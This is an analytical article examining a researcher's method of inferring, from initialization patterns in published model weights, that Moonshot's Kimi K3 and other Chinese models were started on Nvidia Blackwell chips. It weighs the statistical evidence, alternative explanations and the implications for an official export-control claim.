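DePue didn't know K3's seed, so he had to search for the seed and the thread layout together. With the seed, he could have found the layout by generating one table three ways and seeing which version fitted. Jones reports that DePue tried more than six trillion combinations to find matches in published models. DePue then checked the matching combinations on weights he had kept out of the search and, for two models, on real Blackwell chips. He also applied the method to models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

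### The search

For each combination of seed and layout, a program calculates the starting values a chip would have put at certain positions in a table, then measures their correlation with the finished weights at the same positions. According to Owen, DePue kept the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern.

A nearly correct guess scores no better than a wildly wrong one. If the seed is wrong, every generated number is unrelated to the real one. If only the layout is wrong, the numbers match for the first few hundred thousand positions and are unrelated after that. An investigator therefore has to try the combinations of seed and layout one by one. The early positions, where all the layouts agree, are little help in finding the seed first, because the best-preserved weights are those for unused tokens, which developers usually put near the end of the table.

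For the same reason, a successful match gives the exact number of active SMs. Suppose a chip has 148 active SMs and the investigator tries 147. The number of threads falls by less than 1%, from 303,104 to 301,056, but the investigator expects position 1,000,000 to hold a number from thread 96,832 instead of thread 90,688. Nearly every other position is matched to the wrong thread too. A reading of 148 therefore can't be a slightly inaccurate 147 or 150. Jones reproduces DePue's chart of the correlation against the number of SMs for three models. The correlation peaks at 132 for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

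The seed is harder to find than the layout because a 64-bit seed can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. Even if DePue had tried only one layout, six trillion seeds would be about one in three million of the possible values. He could succeed only if the developer had picked a seed from a much smaller range, as people do when they type in a number like 42. If the software picks a long seed at random, the search will almost certainly fail, and the investigator learns nothing about the chip. Unemployment Labs writes of "the newest models we could read" from several companies, which suggests that it could not read some models.

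Searching six trillion combinations is feasible because Philox can produce the number for any position directly. If the program checks each combination at 1,000 positions in the rows for unused tokens, and each position takes a hundred operations, the search takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 17 hours on one GPU doing ten trillion operations per second. Searching the ordinary trained weights would take far longer. If their correlation with the starting values is only 0.01, the program has to check 640,000 positions per combination for the right one to reach 8 sigma, which would take the same GPU more than a year. It therefore makes sense to look for the seed in the unused rows and use the trained weights to confirm it.

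### Chance matches

Anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that fits fairly well by luck. If someone tries N unrelated combinations, the best of them should score about

√(2 ln N)

sigma. For six trillion, ln N is about 29.4, so the best chance match should reach about 7.7 sigma. Unemployment Labs rounds this up to about 8. In a search of this size, luck would produce a score above 8 less than 1% of the time.

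The strongest evidence for each of the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test he reports reaches 20. Any combinations he tried but didn't count, for instance in abandoned early versions of the search, would hardly matter, because a search a thousand times larger would raise the chance score only to about 8.5. He would have had to try about 10⁸⁷ combinations to expect a 20-sigma match by luck.

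Another possible objection is that finished weights are not random. Training fills them with patterns, and patterns can produce correlations that the usual formula doesn't allow for. In this case they can't, because only one of the two lists has to be random. Let w₁ to w_N be the finished weights and x₁ to x_N the starting values that the program generates for a wrong combination, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The score

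Z = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

then follows the standard bell curve whatever the weights are, since the x's are independent draws from a bell curve and the w's are fixed. For weights that average about zero, Z is practically the same as r × √N, the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of weights. The argument needs Philox's numbers to behave like independent draws. They do for this purpose.

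The differences between the models' scores mean less than they seem to, since a model may score higher only because it has more unused tokens or because DePue compared more of its weights. A perfect match across 2,401 weights would score 49 sigma, and one across 1.9 million would score about 1,385. Even at 49 sigma, the probability of a lucky match is too small to take literally, because a mistake in the program is far more likely.

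### Held-out weights and physical chips

A combination that wins a search has an inflated score, because the investigator picked it for scoring high. DePue therefore tested each winner, unchanged, on weights he had held out of the search, as Owen explains.

If a search compares 1,000 weights and none of the six trillion combinations is right, the best match will still have a correlation of about 0.24 by chance. On another 1,000 weights, that combination's correlation will usually be within about 0.03 of zero, while the right combination would keep its correlation. This second test involves only one combination, so the investigator no longer has to allow for trillions of attempts. The usual standard of 5 sigma, which a result meets by chance about once in 3.5 million tries, is then enough.

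Up to this point DePue could rely on a program that simulates how a chip lays out its numbers, but the simulation might be wrong. For instance, PyTorch might treat Blackwell chips differently from older ones. So he ran the initialization on physical chips for two of the models.

Jones reports that a B300 reproduced 445 entire rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's published weights bit for bit, meaning that every stored number was identical down to its last binary digit, and that an H100 did not. If each row has 4,096 numbers, a common width, the 445 rows hold about 1.8 million. Two unrelated weights will sometimes round to the same stored number, but even if this happened one time in ten, the chance of a single entire row matching would be one in 10⁴⁰⁹⁶.

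DePue rented a GB200 and reproduced Kimi K3's pattern on it. Jones describes a matching pattern but not whole rows that match bit for bit, so the evidence is less complete than for V4-Flash. The official claim names the GB300, which has the same layout as the GB200.

These tests make it very implausible that luck or a faulty imitation of the chip produced the pattern, but they don't rule out every other cause. A high sigma means that two lists of numbers did not line up by accident, but it doesn't show why they did. The held-out weights don't help, because they come from the same model as the others. If some other chip had filled the tables in the same way, both sets of weights would match.

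A wrong placement rule would have kept the search from finding a match, so the match is good evidence that DePue had the rule right. The more serious risk of error is in the last step, which infers the type of chip from the number of threads. He tested that step on models whose chips he already knew, and he looked for other chips that could leave the same layout.

### Models with disclosed hardware

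Unemployment Labs found 24 models whose developers had publicly said what hardware they used, and the method agreed with the developer every time. This is a good record, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong for one model in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a method that was wrong for one in five.

The mix of chips tested matters more than the number of models. Correct readings for Hopper chips support the general rule, but they can't show directly that a layout with 152 SMs comes from a GB200 or GB300. The most useful test of that is Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's technical report says it used the GB200 for one phase of the model's training, and DePue got a reading of 152 SMs, the same as for K3. The report doesn't establish which chips Nvidia used for the initialization, but Nvidia had GB200s, used them on this model,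 and is unlikely to have used a rival's chips.

The comparison with disclosures also suggests that developers normally use the same type of chip for initialization and training. When developers disclose their hardware, they usually mean the chips used for training. If they often initialized models on a different type, he should have found some disagreements among the 24 models, but he found none. A company hiding its use of restricted chips might behave differently, though it would have more reason to keep them out of initialization than to use them only there.

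DePue also checked a model that should carry no Nvidia trace. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of job, and a superpod is a large group of chips connected to work as one machine. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's released weights. Finding one would have cast doubt on either Meituan's account or his method.

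This is a weaker test than the 24 agreements, because the search can find nothing for reasons unrelated to the chip. Meituan might have used a seed outside the range he tried, or software with a different rule. A developer that knows about the trace can also avoid leaving one, so a missing trace will be even weaker evidence in future.

The method indicated Hopper chips for the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). It also indicated Hopper for earlier models from each of the four companies whose later models showed Blackwell traces. A method biased toward Blackwell would not have produced these results.

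### The AMD alternative

DePue found one other kind of chip, AMD's MI300X, that can leave the same layouts as Blackwell. It has 304 processing units, AMD's counterpart to SMs. With all of them active, PyTorch would use 622,592 threads and leave a layout quite unlike Blackwell's. But an owner can configure the chip to use only 148 or 152 units, and Owen reports that DePue confirmed that doing so reproduces the two Blackwell layouts.

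To tell the two makers apart, DePue compared small differences in how their chips perform a single calculation. The conversion of Philox's raw numbers into bell-curve values is a natural place for such differences. The raw numbers are whole numbers, and both makers' chips produce them identically. A common way to convert them is the Box–Muller formula,

value = √(−2 ln u) × cos(2πv),

where u and v are two raw numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chips can only approximate logarithms and cosines, and two makers' approximations sometimes differ in the last digit. Most of these differences disappear when the software rounds the values for storage, but a few remain.

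For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue had 377 values for which Nvidia's and AMD's results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training or later processing had changed those weights slightly. If an AMD chip had filled the table, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result, so this firmly rules out AMD for V4-Flash.

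The same test did not show which maker's chip was used for the other five models, including K3, probably because it needs weights that have kept their exact starting values. V4-Flash had hundreds of rows of such weights. A weight that training has changed slightly can still help reveal the layout, but its last digit no longer shows which maker's chip produced it. The GB200 test doesn't identify the maker for K3 either, because it showed that a GB200 leaves K3's pattern, and a suitably configured MI300X would leave the same one.

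Unemployment Labs still considers AMD "very unlikely" for the other five because, as Owen explains, a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. Switching units off to do this would have meant giving up half of every chip it had paid for, and Chinese developers are short of computing power. It would also be a coincidence that all the models have one of the two unit counts found in Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, since an owner could in principle choose many other numbers.

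This reasoning is more convincing for 148 than for 152, the number that matters for K3. Half of the MI300X's 304 units is 152, and AMD's software can split the chip into equal parts that programs treat as separate chips. A company that split its chips in two would get a 152-unit layout without leaving any units unused. This would still be an odd way to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because each half would have only half the chip's memory, and developers of very large models generally want as much memory per chip as they can get. But DePue's case against AMD for K3 depends on a judgment about what a sensible company would do, whereas for V4-Flash he has a measurement.

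Other evidence also makes AMD unlikely for K3. The anonymous sources who spoke to The Information and Bloomberg in July disagreed about which chips Moonshot had used, but all of them described Nvidia chips. The evidence against AMD is a little stronger for DeepSeek than for Moonshot. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the same month as V4-Flash, and a company that had Nvidia's Blackwell chips for one model probably used them for the other. DePue has no comparable result for any Moonshot model.

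If Moonshot used AMD chips, it could still have used restricted hardware, because the US government also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. But K3's weights would then not support the official claim, which is about an Nvidia chip.

### Checking the results independently

Finding a seed takes a long search, but a reader who has the seed and the layout can check it quickly by generating one set of numbers and comparing it with the weights. Philox is a formula, so an ordinary computer can do this without a Blackwell chip.

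DePue's published extracts and scripts cover five models, one of which is DeepSeek-V3, a Hopper model, so they include at most four of the six Blackwell models. Readers who don't trust his extracts can check them against the developers' own files. Repeating a comparison this way would expose an invented match or an arithmetic error, but it doesn't repeat the tests on physical chips. Jones, writing two days after the release, noted that his outlet had not reproduced those tests.

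A fuller replication would start from the developers' files, use separately written code and rerun the initialization on a rented GB200. For K3, it would also help to search harder for weights that training left unchanged, since these might settle the question about AMD. Jones points out that anyone who repeats the physical tests has to specify the software and settings as well as the chip. A failed attempt would be weak evidence until the tester had ruled out a difference in these.

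Moonshot could check DePue's result more easily than anyone, because its engineers presumably know or can look up the seed they used for K3. If he has the wrong seed, the company could show this by publishing the right one and a few lines of code that regenerate part of the table. That makes his finding much easier to refute than an anonymous official's account of a data centre.

DePue had tested only the starting values, but some early coverage treated his results as evidence about training. Tom's Hardware called the method a "clever yet simple way to establish correlation" and described the results as strong evidence that the companies had used the chips for training. Owen noticed that TechCrunch, a technology news site, had also written that the models were trained on restricted chips.

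## What the weights of Moonshot's models show

DePue obtained readings for five of Moonshot's models. K2 and K2.5 carry Hopper traces, and K3 and K3.1-Pro carry Blackwell traces. K2.7-Code, a coding model that came out shortly before K3, carries both.

| Model | Released | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | Six weeks before K3 | Mostly Hopper, with a small part that matches a B200 or B300 |
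| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

### From K2 to K2.7-Code

The evidence from K2's weights agrees with Moonshot's account. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's technical report, mentions a cluster of H800s, which are Hopper chips.

K2.5's reading adds less evidence about Moonshot's chips than it seems to. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Because K2.5 started from K2's weights, it would carry a Hopper trace whichever chips did the additional training. Moonshot disclosed that it used H800s for this training too, but the weights can't confirm that. K2.5 does show that the trace is durable, since it persisted through about 30 trillion tokens of training in all.

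Moonshot posted K2.7-Code in the first half of June 2026. By the same logic, the small Blackwell part must be a newly created table. Most likely Moonshot added a component to its older model and used a B200 or B300 to fill it with starting values. The part must contain more than 303,104 values, because below that number the B200 and GB200 layouts are the same. It could still be less than a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, and one chip could have filled it in a moment. The trace suggests that Moonshot had access to at least one B200 or B300 by June, but doesn't show how many.

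Moonshot could also have taken the part from another developer's model. AI companies often do this, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an essay on Moonshot's account of K3, describes it as standard practice for the vision encoder, the component that processes images. If Moonshot did so, the Blackwell chip might have belonged to a company that was free to buy it. DePue doesn't count K2.7-Code among his six Blackwell models.

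### K3 and K3.1-Pro

K3's trace is harder to explain by borrowing because it is not confined to a small added part. K3 also does not appear to be an enlarged K2. It has nearly three times as many parameters and a different internal design. If Moonshot had reused K2's tables, DePue should have found a Hopper trace in them, as he did in K2.7-Code. Moonshot also trained K3's vision encoder from scratch, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

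The trace also roughly dates Moonshot's access to a GB200 or GB300. If the main training run took two to three months, as Unemployment Labs assumes, Moonshot had access by mid-May at the latest, and probably earlier, since developers spend weeks refining a model after its main run. Moonshot may well have initialized K3 before it made the new part of K2.7-Code, so the order in which it released the models doesn't show which kind of Blackwell chip it got first.

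K3.1-Pro came out about four months later, and DePue found that it starts from the same seed as K3. The two models would therefore have had the same starting values if their tables have the same shapes and the program filled them in the same order. The seeds may match because Moonshot continued post-training a saved copy of K3 (post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks). Or Moonshot may have trained a new model from scratch and left the old seed in a settings file.

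Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro is a refined K3, and the name and the short interval between the models are consistent with that. Outsiders could check by comparing the two models' finished weights. Post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so most of a refined K3's weights should be almost the same as the original's. If the models came from separate training runs, the learned parts would differ much more, even if both runs started from identical values.

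If K3.1-Pro is a refined K3, DePue has found the same trace in both models. K3.1-Pro would carry K3's trace even if Moonshot had done all the later work on other hardware, so it would not be evidence that Moonshot still had Blackwell chips in the autumn. The evidence from the weights would then be one full-size model initialized on a GB200 or GB300, plus the small part of K2.7-Code.

### What Moonshot disclosed about K3

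Unemployment Labs lists a hardware disclosure for K2 and K2.5 but none for K3. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't name the chips used to train the model, though Moonshot promised more about training in a technical report. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* covers that report's section on training systems in some detail and names only one chip, the L20, a modest Nvidia card that Moonshot used to test software K3 had written.

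In the launch post, Moonshot also describes testing how well K3 and its rivals could speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, using Nvidia's H200 and a chip "from an alternative vendor". James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, took Moonshot's disclosures to point to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier, but these were the chips used for the programming test. The test suggests that Moonshot had some H200s, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3. The unnamed vendor could be a Chinese chipmaker or even AMD.

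K3's number formats are another doubtful clue. Moonshot prepared the model to use MXFP4 and MXFP8, 4-bit and 8-bit formats that Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can process directly. However, it introduced them only after the main training run and gave "broad hardware compatibility" as the reason. Developers can also imitate such formats on older chips. NVIDIA (2026) lists GB300s as the test hardware for K3, but that refers to Nvidia's own tests of the finished model.

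Moonshot named the chips behind K2 and K2.5 but not those behind K3. It may have had an innocent reason, since many developers never name their chips and K3 was a more valuable product than K2. But Moonshot stopped naming its chips with the same model in which the trace changes from an older chip to one that needs an American licence.

### The other Chinese developers

Three other companies made the same change at about the same time:

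| Company | Latest model with a Hopper trace | First models with a Blackwell trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, B200 or B300; V4-Pro, GB200 or GB300 (April 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, B200 or B300 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, GB200 or GB300 (October 2026) |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest models DePue could read | None found |

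These are release dates, so the companies had the chips earlier, probably by some months. For DeepSeek, the change could have come at almost any time in the 16 months between V3 and V4. Despite its name, Ling-3.1-flash can't be Ling-3.0-flash with more training, because it would then have inherited a Hopper trace, so Ant Group must have initialized a new model.

The Hopper readings in the last row don't show that those five companies lack Blackwell chips. K2.7-Code is almost entirely a Hopper model by this method, yet Moonshot had probably already initialized K3 on Blackwell when it posted K2.7-Code. Alibaba or Tencent could likewise have a Blackwell model still in training or in a release that DePue couldn't read.

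### How many chips K3 needed

The weights don't record how many chips took part in training. Unemployment Labs estimates the number from the amount of arithmetic, again assuming that chips run at 35% of their rated speed:

number of chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) / (chip speed × 0.35 × training time).

The best estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would fill about 28 to 42 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The wider range is 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs.

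The formula needs two facts about the model. Moonshot has published the number of active parameters, 104 billion, but NVIDIA lists the number of training tokens as "Undisclosed", so anyone using the formula has to guess it. The table below shows how much the guess affects the result. It uses the GB200's speed on 16-bit numbers, about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second.

| Training tokens | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a 60-day run |
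|---|---|---|
| 11 trillion | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 15.5 trillion (the same as K2) | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 22 trillion | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 trillion | 2,800 | 4,100 |
| 58 trillion | 5,300 | 8,000 |

The row for 22 trillion tokens reproduces DePue's best estimate. To cover his whole range, the token count has to vary from 11 trillion to 58 trillion, more than a factor of five, while the length of the run varies only by a factor of 1.5. The range is therefore so wide mainly because the token count is unknown.

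A GB200 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if Moonshot had done all the arithmetic in 8 bits at the same 35% utilization, every figure in the table would halve. The earlier estimate of 70 days on a thousand B200s was lower than DePue's because it assumed 8-bit arithmetic and only as much training text as K2 had.

DePue's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, only slightly below his estimate for K3. But V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so K3 needs more than twice as much arithmetic per token. If DePue assumed runs of the same length, he must have assumed that Moonshot used about half as much text as DeepSeek. That may be right, but if Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek, K3 would have needed about 4,000 to 5,000 chips.

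DePue tested the formula on DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed using 2,048 chips, and got an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% of an H800's 16-bit speed, that would take about 110,000 GPU-days, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main run, which is 111,000 GPU-days.

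The agreement is very good, but a little lucky. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, so its chips ran at well under 35% of their 8-bit speed, and using the 16-bit speed happens to give about the right answer. More importantly, the check used V3's token count, which DeepSeek had published, so it supports the formula and the 35% but not a guess about how much text Moonshot used.

Even with the right token count, the formula gives only the number of GPU-days. The best estimate for K3 is about 180,000, which could mean 2,000 chips for three months or 8,000 for a little over three weeks. Some developers choose the shorter run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days in the main run, or about 135,000 GPU-days. They then used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding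 success at tasks. This stage took more than twice the GPU-days of the main run.

Moonshot also trained K3 with a lot of reinforcement learning. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model could practise or take tests, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DePue's estimate excludes this stage, experiments and failed runs, so Moonshot's total chip use for K3 was probably much higher. Some of the excluded work could have run on other hardware.

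### The cost, and the assumption behind it

Unemployment Labs estimates that a Blackwell GPU costs roughly $70,000. It based this on a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest of the clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and the clusters for DeepSeek's two V4 models, K3, M3 and Ling-3.1-flash would together cost more than half a billion dollars. DePue made no separate estimate for K3.1-Pro. For K3, the wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips would cost $70 million to $560 million.

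These are prices for buying the chips. If Moonshot rented them, it paid for only a few months' use, which would be much cheaper. Unemployment Labs also thinks the companies have probably spent billions in total on export-controlled GPUs. This is plausible, given how much work the estimates leave out, but it is much more speculative than the cost estimates for the training clusters.

All the chip counts assume that each company trained its model on the same type of chip that initialized it. The formula can't test this assumption because it gives a count for any type of chip. On H200s, the same K3 run would take about 5,100 chips for 90 days or 7,600 for 60, a large cluster but one that a well-funded company could plausibly rent. K3's size therefore doesn't show that Moonshot needed Blackwell chips to train it. If Moonshot used them only for initialization, it might have needed just a few,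 and the estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 would not apply.

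## How far the findings confirm the official claim

DePue's readings strongly support the part of the official claim about which chips Moonshot had. Their support for the part about training is less direct, and they are not evidence for or against the rest.

| Part of the official claim | What DePue found | How far this confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips | A Blackwell layout in K3 and K3.1-Pro | Strongly supported |
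| The chips were GB300s | 152 active SMs, as in a GB200 or GB300 | Consistent, but a GB200 fits equally well |
| Moonshot likely used them for training | A Blackwell layout in K3's starting values | Supported but not proved |
| Moonshot acquired servers containing them | Nothing | Untested |
| Moonshot used some of them in Thailand | Nothing | Untested |
| Moonshot broke US export rules | Nothing | Untested |
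| Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable | Nothing | Untested |

Kratsios didn't state the claim in the first row separately, but everything he wrote about the chips implies it. The main remaining doubt is whether Moonshot used AMD chips in an unusual configuration.

The weights can't show who owned the chips, because a rented chip produces the same pattern as an owned one. DePue, for example, reproduced K3's pattern on a rented GB200. The weights also can't show whether Moonshot broke the law. US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

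DePue's method can't show whether Moonshot distilled Fable, meaning trained K3 on its outputs. The method relies on the model's starting values, which a developer creates before the model processes any text, so they would be the same either way. Other features of K3 might reveal distillation, but the method doesn't look for them.

### Which Blackwell chips Moonshot used

K3's reading fits the particular Blackwell chip that Kratsios named. The GB300 has 152 active SMs, and the reading was 152, not 148. He could not have learned this from the weights, which were not yet public, but he could have been right by luck. Four of the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell have the 152-SM layout, so someone who knew only that Moonshot had Blackwell chips would have had a good chance of naming a chip with that layout. The match is modest evidence that Kratsios had specific information.

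K3's reading is harder to reconcile with the eight-chip Blackwell servers in The Information's account, which Tom's Hardware summarized. If Moonshot had also initialized K3 on those servers, they would normally have left a 148-SM layout.

Kratsios did not mention B200s or B300s. DePue found a 148-SM layout in Moonshot's K2.7-Code, but only in its small, newer part. If Moonshot made that part itself, rather than taking it from another developer's model, then Moonshot had access to both kinds of Blackwell hardware by June. It might have initialized K3 on one kind and partly trained it on the other, which would reconcile the two accounts.

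### From initialization to training

Normally the same cluster creates a model's starting values and trains it, because the training program creates those values as its first step. K3's size is another reason to use one cluster. At two bytes each, its 2.8 trillion values take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 30 GB200s. A company with only a few such chips would have to create the starting values in pieces, save them and load them onto the machines that did the training.

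No technical barrier stops a developer from initializing a model on Blackwell chips and training it on Hopper chips. Copying 5.6 terabytes from one to the other would be a nuisance, but it would take only about 75 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The inference that a model initialized on Blackwell chips was also trained on them therefore depends on the lack of a good reason to switch.

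Owen mentions two exceptions: using separate systems to create the starting values and to train the model, and using a mix of chips. Either might happen for ordinary reasons. Engineers might test a new design on whatever machines are free, then reuse the saved starting values in the main run so they can compare the results. A company might also begin training on one cluster and move to a larger one when it becomes available, in which case the Blackwell chips would have done some of the training, though perhaps not most of it. In a mixed cluster, the program may create the starting values on one group of chips and copy them to the others, so a single layout appears throughout the model.

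A company that gets its computing power from several suppliers is more likely to do these things than one with a large cluster of its own. The July accounts suggest that Moonshot was relying on several suppliers. This makes DePue's 24 agreements with disclosed hardware a little less reassuring. If developers switched chips for one model in eight, there would still be about a 4% chance that all 24 agreed. Developers that disclose their hardware may also have the simplest arrangements.

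The most important rival account comes from people close to Moonshot, who told Bloomberg that the company trained K3 on a large cluster of H200s. If Moonshot had initialized K3 on that cluster in the usual way, the model would carry a Hopper layout. Either the chips were not H200s, or Moonshot initialized K3 somewhere else and then moved it. The first explanation is simpler, and it fits Alibaba's denial that the chips it rented to Moonshot were H200s. Bloomberg placed the cluster in Thailand, so it is possible that Kratsios was talking about the same machines and that they contained GB300s, but nobody has published evidence for that.

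It is more likely than not that Moonshot did at least a substantial part of K3's training on Blackwell chips. How likely depends on how often companies in Moonshot's position move models between clusters, which outsiders don't know.

Unemployment Labs is not always careful about how much the trace proves. In the summary, DePue writes that the trace "supports, without proving" that Blackwell did the training, and his table of models accurately labels the column of chip types "Chip the model was started on". But his first main finding is that six models "read as Blackwell-trained", which could be shorthand for a test result. His second finding, that Chinese companies "started training on Blackwell relatively recently", has no such qualification and goes further than the method allows.

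*Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, described the models as trained on Blackwell chips but cautioned that Moonshot and the others did not necessarily train their models entirely on Nvidia chips or break the law.

### How independent the two sources are

As far as anyone can tell, Kratsios and DePue had no evidence in common. This matters because a second source adds support only if it did not get its conclusion from the first. Kratsios posted almost four months before DePue published, so he can't have relied on DePue's results. He relied on undisclosed information from before Moonshot released the files that DePue worked from.

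But DePue knew what answer to expect because, as he notes in his summary, US officials and press reports had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips. A researcher who expects a result may look harder for it, or stop looking once he has found it.

This could easily have influenced which models DePue examined first, but it is much harder to see how it could have produced the matches. His search covered trillions of combinations, including Hopper layouts, and hoping for a match would not raise a wrong combination's score to 20 sigma.

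His results also don't look like those of someone who set out to confirm the allegations. He found Blackwell layouts in models from MiniMax and Ant Group, which the official claims he cites did not name. He found only Hopper layouts in the newest models he could read from Alibaba and four other companies, although finding Blackwell layouts in models from a company as large as Alibaba would have made a bigger story. He also included K2.7-Code, an awkward case he could have left out.

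DePue's expectations are more likely to have affected his interpretation. He had no measurement that ruled out AMD chips for K3, so he had to judge how plausible they were, and someone who already believed that Moonshot had Blackwells would find AMD easier to dismiss. The same applies to his inference from initialization to training. Readers can be very confident in the 152-SM layout without accepting either conclusion.

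Later articles from TechCrunch and the outlets that followed it don't add confirmation, because they were reporting on DePue's study and Kratsios's post. The Information's anonymous sources may be a third line of evidence, unless they and Kratsios learned about the chips from the same people.

### A worked example in probabilities

The effect of DePue's reading depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand and on how much better the claim explains the reading than its alternatives do. Bayes' rule combines the two:

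odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A reader in October might have thought it 60% likely, based on the official claim and the press reports, that Moonshot had access to GB200s or GB300s when it made K3. Those are odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

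Suppose also that DePue had a 54% chance of getting his result if Moonshot had such chips. The chance is well below 100% because the company might have started K3 on other hardware or used a seed that he couldn't find. Suppose the chance was 3% if Moonshot had no such chips, to allow for AMD chips, a mistake in the analysis or an unforeseen cause. The likelihood ratio is 54/3, or 18. The new odds are 1.5 × 18 = 27, so the probability that Moonshot had such chips is 27/28, or about 96%.

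The likelihood ratio is only 18, even though the result is at least 49 sigma above chance, because sigma measures only how unlikely a match is by luck, and luck accounts for almost none of the 3%. Raising the score from 49 sigma to 1,385 would not change the ratio, but a measurement that ruled out AMD for K3 would increase it.

Readers who disagree with these figures can substitute their own:

| Probability before | After, if the ratio is 5 | After, if the ratio is 18 | After, if the ratio is 100 |
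|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 82% | 96% |
| 40% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |

Even a reader who thought the claim unlikely in October should now think it probable, unless they believe something else could easily have produced the reading.

The probability that Moonshot trained K3 on these chips must be lower, because the chips that initialized K3 may not have done most of its training. If there is a 90% chance that they did, the probability is about 0.96 × 0.9, or 86%. A reader who gives more weight to the Bloomberg account might put that chance at 70%, which would give 67%.

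If Moonshot had the chips, the likelihood ratio for the claim that some of them were in Thailand is about 1. A GB300 fills a table with the same numbers in any country, so the weights don't show where the chips were. A reader who thought it 50% likely that some were in Thailand would still think it 50% likely after seeing the weights.

For a reader who was unsure whether Moonshot had the chips at all, the findings also raise the probability that it had access to them in Thailand. If that reader put the probability of access at 60%, split evenly between Thailand and elsewhere, the probability for Thailand was 30%, and it rises to 48% when the 60% rises to 96%. This increase comes entirely from the stronger evidence of access, and the probability of access elsewhere rises by the same amount.

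Kratsios was probably right about the chips, but this makes his claims about distillation and Thailand only slightly more credible, because he may have learned about each subject from different people. Information about Fable's outputs, for instance, might come from Anthropic's records, which would contain nothing about Moonshot's servers.

### Evidence that would test the rest

The untested parts of the claim are about transactions and locations, so evidence for them has to come from records or the chips themselves. To confirm the whole claim about the chips, investigators would need both purchase records and a data centre's usage logs, because one company can own a server that another uses.

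According to Stan, the financing papers for the B300 servers in Qingyang list the number of servers, the manufacturer (Super Micro), the city, the rental price and the owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin. If the papers are accurate, Moonshot rented these servers and did not acquire them.

The Lingmeixin records may not be enough on their own to confirm the official claim. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked about the records, they no longer mentioned Moonshot. They also don't show how Lingmeixin's supplier obtained the servers, which investigators would need to know to decide whether anyone had broken US law.

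Investigators would also have to check that the records covered the right machines. Reporters have connected Moonshot with Blackwell chips in several places, and the company kept looking for more after K3. In November it gave up a deal for access to Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A record from Indonesia or Qingyang could therefore be genuine but unrelated to K3.

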